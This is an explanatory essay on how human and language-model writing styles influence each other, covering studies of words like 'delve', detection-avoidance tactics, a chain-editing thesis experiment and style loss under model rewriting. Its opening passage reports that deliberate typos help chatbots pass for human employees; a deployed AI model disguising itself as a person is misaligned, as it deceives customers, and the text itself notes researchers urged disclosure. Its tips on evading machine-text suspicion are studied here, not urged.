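In these experiments, errors most clearly helped customer service agents, several of which were chatbots. Agents that corrected a typo seemed more human and no less competent in general, and in two of the experiments participants also expected them to be more helpful. Most of the 403 people in a pilot survey had thought customers would be less interested in dealing with an agent that made and corrected typos, and only 18% could think of a situation in which a typo might help. The experiments therefore give better support for adding typos to a company that wants its chatbot to pass for an employee than to a person who wants readers to believe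 they wrote their own letter. Bluvstein and colleagues recognised the risk that typos could help chatbots pass for people and urged companies to say openly when an agent is a chatbot.

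## How writers and models adapt to each other

People who read a lot of machine-written text pick up some of its habits, mostly without noticing, while people who worry about being suspected of using a model drop the notorious ones. Because human writing is shifting and developers keep changing the models, a cue that works one year can mislead readers the next.

### Picking up a model's words

Published writing is poor evidence that people have absorbed a model's vocabulary, because a word like "delve" can get into an article directly from the model. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that words associated with language models became far more common in scholarly databases after ChatGPT's release and increasingly appear together in the same papers. Researchers who pasted in a model's sentences would produce that pattern even if their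 own vocabulary had not changed.

Unscripted speech is better evidence than writing that people have adopted words from models, because nobody can paste a word into a conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues studied podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), whose current version covers episodes up to April 2026. They kept 824,634 English episodes in which at least two people talked and a program judged the speech to be spontaneous. To find words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, they had GPT models polish texts written before its release and compared the vocabulary before and after, which put "delve" at the top of the list.

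Yakura and colleagues then estimated how often podcasters would have said "delve" and other words ChatGPT favours if it had never been released. For each favoured word, they found up to 100 other words whose use had followed a similar path over the six years before the release, and weighted them to match that path as closely as possible. The weighted average of those words' use after the release was their estimate. They left out the 20 words closest in meaning to each favoured word. If "delve" had displaced "explore", for instance, comparing the two would have exaggerated the rise of "delve". They also used only comparison words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids.

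In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% above its estimated trend 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, and sports podcasts showed no rise. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in various earlier months, they found no change in the trends of these words.

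An experiment with 496 people suggests that the words can spread through conversations with chatbots. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used the same randomly chosen word from each of several pairs, such as "mug" and "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud for an imagined human player. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 had noticed anything about its vocabulary.

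The test came minutes after the game, so it can't show how long the effect lasts. People copy words from human partners about as much. A popular model is unusual mainly because it exposes millions of people to the same style. Someone who has picked up that style without noticing may look to a suspicious reader like someone who used a model.

### Dropping the words that readers know

For *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words in the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million papers posted on the preprint site arXiv between 2018 and 2024. In March and April 2024, two widely cited articles named words such as "intricate", "pivotal" and "showcasing" as signs of ChatGPT. From April, these words and "delve" became less common in abstracts. "Significant" and "additionally" kept becoming more common, although Geng and Trotta had identified them as ChatGPT favourites in an article that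 same April. That article had 11 citations when they checked, compared with 87 and 58 for the other two.

Geng and Trotta conclude that authors kept using models but removed the words that had a bad reputation. Other researchers had attributed the decline in the use of "delve" to OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but Geng and Trotta reply that the decline began too early for that.

Measurements by Yakura and colleagues suggest that "delve" became less common partly because newer models use it less and partly because writers remove it. Polishing scientific abstracts with GPT-3.5 multiplied the odds that an abstract contained "delve" by about 380. The figure was 100 for GPT-4 Turbo, 40 for GPT-4o and 0.7 for GPT-5, which used the word less than human authors had. The change of model must therefore explain much of the later decline, but abstracts polished with GPT-4o would still have contained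 "delve" far more often than the originals if nobody had taken it out.

Podcasts provide separate evidence that speakers avoid "delve". Its use peaked around mid-2024, then fell below the rate projected from before ChatGPT's release, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and by 35% in a sample of podcasts of all kinds. If speakers had only stopped hearing the word from models, their use would probably have returned to its old rate. GPT-5's lower use of "delve" is also an unlikely cause, because words that ChatGPT underuses did not become rarer in speech. The size of the drop is uncertain because the 95% interval for the 35% figure runs from 7% to 57% and the projection extends more than three years past ChatGPT's release.

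"Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their estimated paths in the science and technology podcasts. In abstracts, "is" and "are" kept slowly declining, a change that Geng and Trotta attribute to models and that hardly any reader would notice. Human prose may therefore be becoming less like model prose in the few features people discuss, but more like it in many others.

Readers' beliefs lag behind these changes. Anyone who still takes "delve" as a sign of machine writing is relying on how models wrote in 2023 and 2024. In abstracts polished by GPT-5, the word is slightly rarer than it was in human abstracts before ChatGPT, so its likelihood ratio there is below 1.

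### How suspicion can increase the use of models

A decline in the use of a suspicious word does not mean people are using language models less. Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, show with a mathematical model that suspicion can even make some writers use language models more. Their analysis covers both detection software and the informal judgments of readers who look for words like "delve".

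They suppose that a writer decides how much of the work to give to a language model and whether to remove the suspicious mark afterwards. The writer cares about the quality of the text, the effort of writing, the effort of removing the mark, and a penalty if readers notice it. In the table's invented example, the mark is a set of clichés that also make the text worse. All the figures are losses, so the writer wants the lowest total.

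| | Writes alone | Shares the work | Leaves it all to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort of writing | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Quality lost to clichés | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| **Total if nobody is suspicious** | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Effort of removing the clichés | 0 | 5 | 5.5 |
| **Total if the writer has to remove them** | 6 | 8 | 5.5 |

When nobody is suspicious, this writer shares the work with the model, because a fully machine-written text would have too many clichés. When readers punish clichés severely, the writer has to remove them anyway. Removing all of them takes barely more effort than removing a few, so the best choice is to let the model write the whole text and then remove the clichés.

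Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that such writers can exist, but not that they are common. They also prove that suspicion can lower a text's quality even when readers punish a genuine fault, because a writer may give up the model's help with things it did well. The mark itself never becomes rarer when writers first get access to a model, or more common when readers begin to punish it. In arXiv abstracts, they found that more words rose and then fell in frequency after language models arrived than in earlier periods of the past decade.

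If a reader distrusts polished prose, for example, a writer can satisfy them by adding typos with an automated tool, which takes far less effort than writing without a model.

### The Amsterdam chain experiment

Mezeklieva ran the most direct test of what happens when writers and a model keep responding to each other, for a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam in July 2026. The experiment borrows a design from research on the evolution of language, in which each participant's output becomes the next participant's starting point.

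OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 21 news articles of about 200 words, and each went through a chain of five people, who each edited the previous version. The 105 participants, all native English speakers recruited online, worked sentence by sentence to make the article seem more convincingly human. They were asked to imagine a professor judging whether it was authentic. They explained each edit and said whether they thought their version seemed more human than the one they had received.

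Each participant also saw two other articles as examples of how the model currently wrote. In the first round, these were GPT-5.2's unedited articles from other chains. In later rounds, Mezeklieva gave GPT-5.2 the previous person's edits and explanations and told it to edit two articles from other chains in the same way. If a participant replaced formal words with plain ones, the next person would therefore see examples in which the model also used plain words.

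A chain would have ended early if two people in a row had said their edits did not help. This never happened, so all 21 chains lasted five rounds. Five participants said they had failed, three of them in the last round, and three of the five had changed nothing.

Mezeklieva measured three features of the edited texts. One was lexical diversity, or how varied the vocabulary is, scored with MTLD. MTLD is the average number of words it takes for the share of different words in a stretch of text to fall below 72%, so a higher score means a more varied vocabulary. The p-values in the table account for the eight tests Mezeklieva had planned.

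| Feature | Change per round | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity (MTLD) | −10.4 points | below 0.001 |
| Sentence complexity | almost none | 1.0 |
| Errors per word | about +18% | 0.061 |

Lexical diversity fell steadily, and this result held when Mezeklieva allowed each chain its own rate of decline. Articles that started with the most varied vocabulary lost the most diversity.

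Errors rose to about 0.7 per 100 words by the second round and then levelled off, so the 18% is an average of uneven changes. At that rate, a 200-word article contains one or two mistakes. The trend was not statistically significant after correction. Few of the errors were typos. A proofreading program found only grammatical errors in the first round, and mostly problems with punctuation and capital letters after that. Some errors were deliberate. One participant explained an edit with "because AI's don't make simple typos like this", but most people who wanted an article to seem human evidently preferred to use simpler words, shorten sentences and cut examples.

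Mezeklieva expected people to change words first, then the structure of the text once the obvious words were gone. A statistical analysis of their explanations found no such steady shift. It found hints that some of their reasons changed direction midway and then changed back, but a simpler model without the reversal fitted the data better after accounting for complexity.

### What the chains leave open

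The finding that all the chains lasted five rounds is weaker than it sounds, because the participants judged their own success and no independent reader checked. People who have just spent 20 minutes improving a text are likely to think it has improved, and participants in other experiments have been confident but wrong about machine text. The chains show that people can keep finding things to change, but those changes may or may not make readers more likely to believe that a person wrote the text.

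The experiment also had no control group. People asked only to improve a news article might simplify its vocabulary too, particularly when in a hurry. The experiment also lacked chains in which the model's examples never changed, so nobody can tell whether participants were responding to the adapting model or to their existing idea of machine prose. Mezeklieva suspects that two short examples may not have been enough to change that idea.

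The adaptation was also simulated. GPT-5.2 followed a prompt containing one person's edits and was not retrained. Developers retrain their models on vast numbers of texts and on raters' preferences, so one writer's trick would reach a model slowly and mixed with the rest of the training data.

The thesis also can't show whether the fall in lexical diversity made the articles less like human writing, because it has no human-written articles on the same subjects for comparison. If GPT-5.2's news articles had the unusually varied vocabulary that Shan, Lee and Hao found in recent models, the participants may have removed a sign of machine writing by choosing simpler words.

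### Slang needs company

Mezeklieva attributes the simpler vocabulary to the participants working alone. People who want to set themselves apart through language usually invent new forms. In 1976 the linguist Michael Halliday called the extreme case an anti-language, a variety that a marginalised group creates in opposition to the society around it, such as the slang of thieves and prisoners. Verlan, which began among young people in the suburbs of Paris, reverses syllables, so "branché" (cool) becomes "chébran". Its speakers turned "arabe" into "beur" and then reversed that to get "rebeu".

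An anti-language has to keep changing because outsiders learn its words, much as models learn from human writing. Its speakers can keep changing it because they meet, hear one another's inventions and settle on some of them. A listener has to know the word "chébran" already to take it as a sign that the speaker belongs.

A job applicant writing to a stranger cannot agree with them beforehand on a sign of human authorship. An invented word would look like a mistake or confuse the recruiter, and it could not mean "a person wrote this" until many people had agreed that it did. Replacing a formal word with a plain one needs no agreement, is quick, and suits almost any kind of writing. If many writers separately choose this safe option, each may feel more individual while their prose becomes more alike.

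Mezeklieva cites a 2026 interpretation that "brain rot" slang, the absurd and fast-changing expressions popular with children and teenagers, is a way of keeping ahead of AI. This fits the argument because the slang's users have a community. But the experiment did not compare participants who could talk to one another with participants who couldn't, so it is still a hypothesis that working alone mattered.

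The thesis's evidence that the texts became more alike is also weaker than it might seem. Mezeklieva joined all the articles from each round into one text and found that its MTLD score fell as well. But MTLD is calculated over stretches of perhaps 100 to 300 words, which cover only a couple of 200-word articles, so the joined text's score mostly repeats the scores of the separate articles. Testing whether writers grow more alike requires comparing their texts directly.

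### Editing a machine draft until it sounds like oneself

Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, made that comparison for people who edit a model's draft. Their 81 participants worked on texts in which personal style matters, such as wedding vows and letters of apology. They wrote some of the texts alone. For the others, they listed the details they wanted, received a draft of about 150 words from OpenAI's o4-mini, and edited it to sound like themselves.

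The researchers measured style with LUAR, a program trained to recognise when two texts have the same author. Editing moved the drafts more towards each participant's own unassisted writing than towards other people's, so participants were adding some of their own style. But the edited drafts were still 1.43 standard deviations closer to the model's style than to their editors'.

Edited drafts by different people were also more similar to one another than unassisted texts were, by 1.42 standard deviations. On average, a participant's edited draft was closer to a stranger's edited draft than to the participant's own unassisted writing. Yet participants rated their edited drafts as just as true to their personal style as the texts they had written alone.

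A writer who edits a model's draft, adds a typo and feels the result is now personal may therefore be wrong about most of the text. Baumler's measure comes from a program that is sensitive to style, and untrained readers might see no difference, so how much this matters depends on the reader.

The same loss occurs when the person writes first and the model edits. For *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) trained programs, including LUAR, to recognise who wrote blog posts and workplace emails from before modern language models. They then had a small model, Qwen2.5, rewrite other texts by the same people for clarity and professionalism. LUAR's accuracy at picking the right blogger out of 50 fell from 81.5% on the original posts to 15% on the rewritten ones. For email, it fell from 71.3% to about 19%. Larger commercial models had similar effects, and the rewritten texts also became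 harder to tell apart from one another.

Correcting only spelling and grammar removed much less of a writer's style. Someone worried about sounding like a machine would therefore lose little of their own style by having a program fix their mistakes, and far more by asking a model to rewrite the message and then adding a mistake.

### Which marks would be slow to copy

Users can get a model to misspell a word, and they can remove "delve" with one instruction or a quick search. A longer-lasting sign of a human writer would have to be something that users can't get with a simple request and that developers have little reason to train for.

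Habits that annoy readers only when repeated may meet the second condition. Zamaraeva and colleagues examined the ratings that developers use to tune models, looking for the reason models use "rather than" so often. The raters favoured answers that used the phrase, as did openly available models trained to predict raters' preferences. Instructing models to be honest made them use it more. A single contrast can make an answer seem careful, and a rater who sees one answer at a time doesn't see how often contrasts recur in a long document.

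Zamaraeva and colleagues therefore expect that if developers trained models to avoid "rather than", the same habit would reappear in another form. Consistent with this, GPT-5 stopped overusing most of the words typical of its predecessors, and GPT-6-sol later used "rather than" in every paper it wrote for the researchers. On this view, the absence of such habits would remain a sign of a human writer for some time, at least in texts long enough to show them. The prediction is untested and applies to models in their default style.

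Raters who compare single answers also can't reward variety from one text to the next. A teacher reading thirty essays might notice that tuned models' texts are alike, but a recruiter reading a single letter has nothing to compare it with.

A person's own style is the most promising candidate, since it consists of many small habits that the writer could not list in an instruction. Malik and Awan partly tested this in one version of their experiment, where they told the model to improve each message while keeping its author's voice. LUAR still lost most of its ability to recognise who wrote the messages, even though the model had the originals to work from. The imitated reviews described earlier are further evidence, since they kept the models' own style.

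Fine-tuning a model copies a person's style much better than prompting does, as Chakrabarty and colleagues showed with their imitations of living authors. It requires enough of the person's writing, which famous authors have already published. Ordinary people haven't, but someone who wants a model to write in their own name can train it on years of their own emails.

Readers can also recognise a writer by personal style only if they already know that style. LUAR had an average of 60 earlier posts by each blogger to learn from. When Malik and Awan pooled several messages by the same person, it identified all 20 bloggers from eight original posts each, but with rewritten posts its accuracy levelled off at about half. Colleagues and teachers may have as much material, but nobody has tested whether they notice when a model has taken over the writing.
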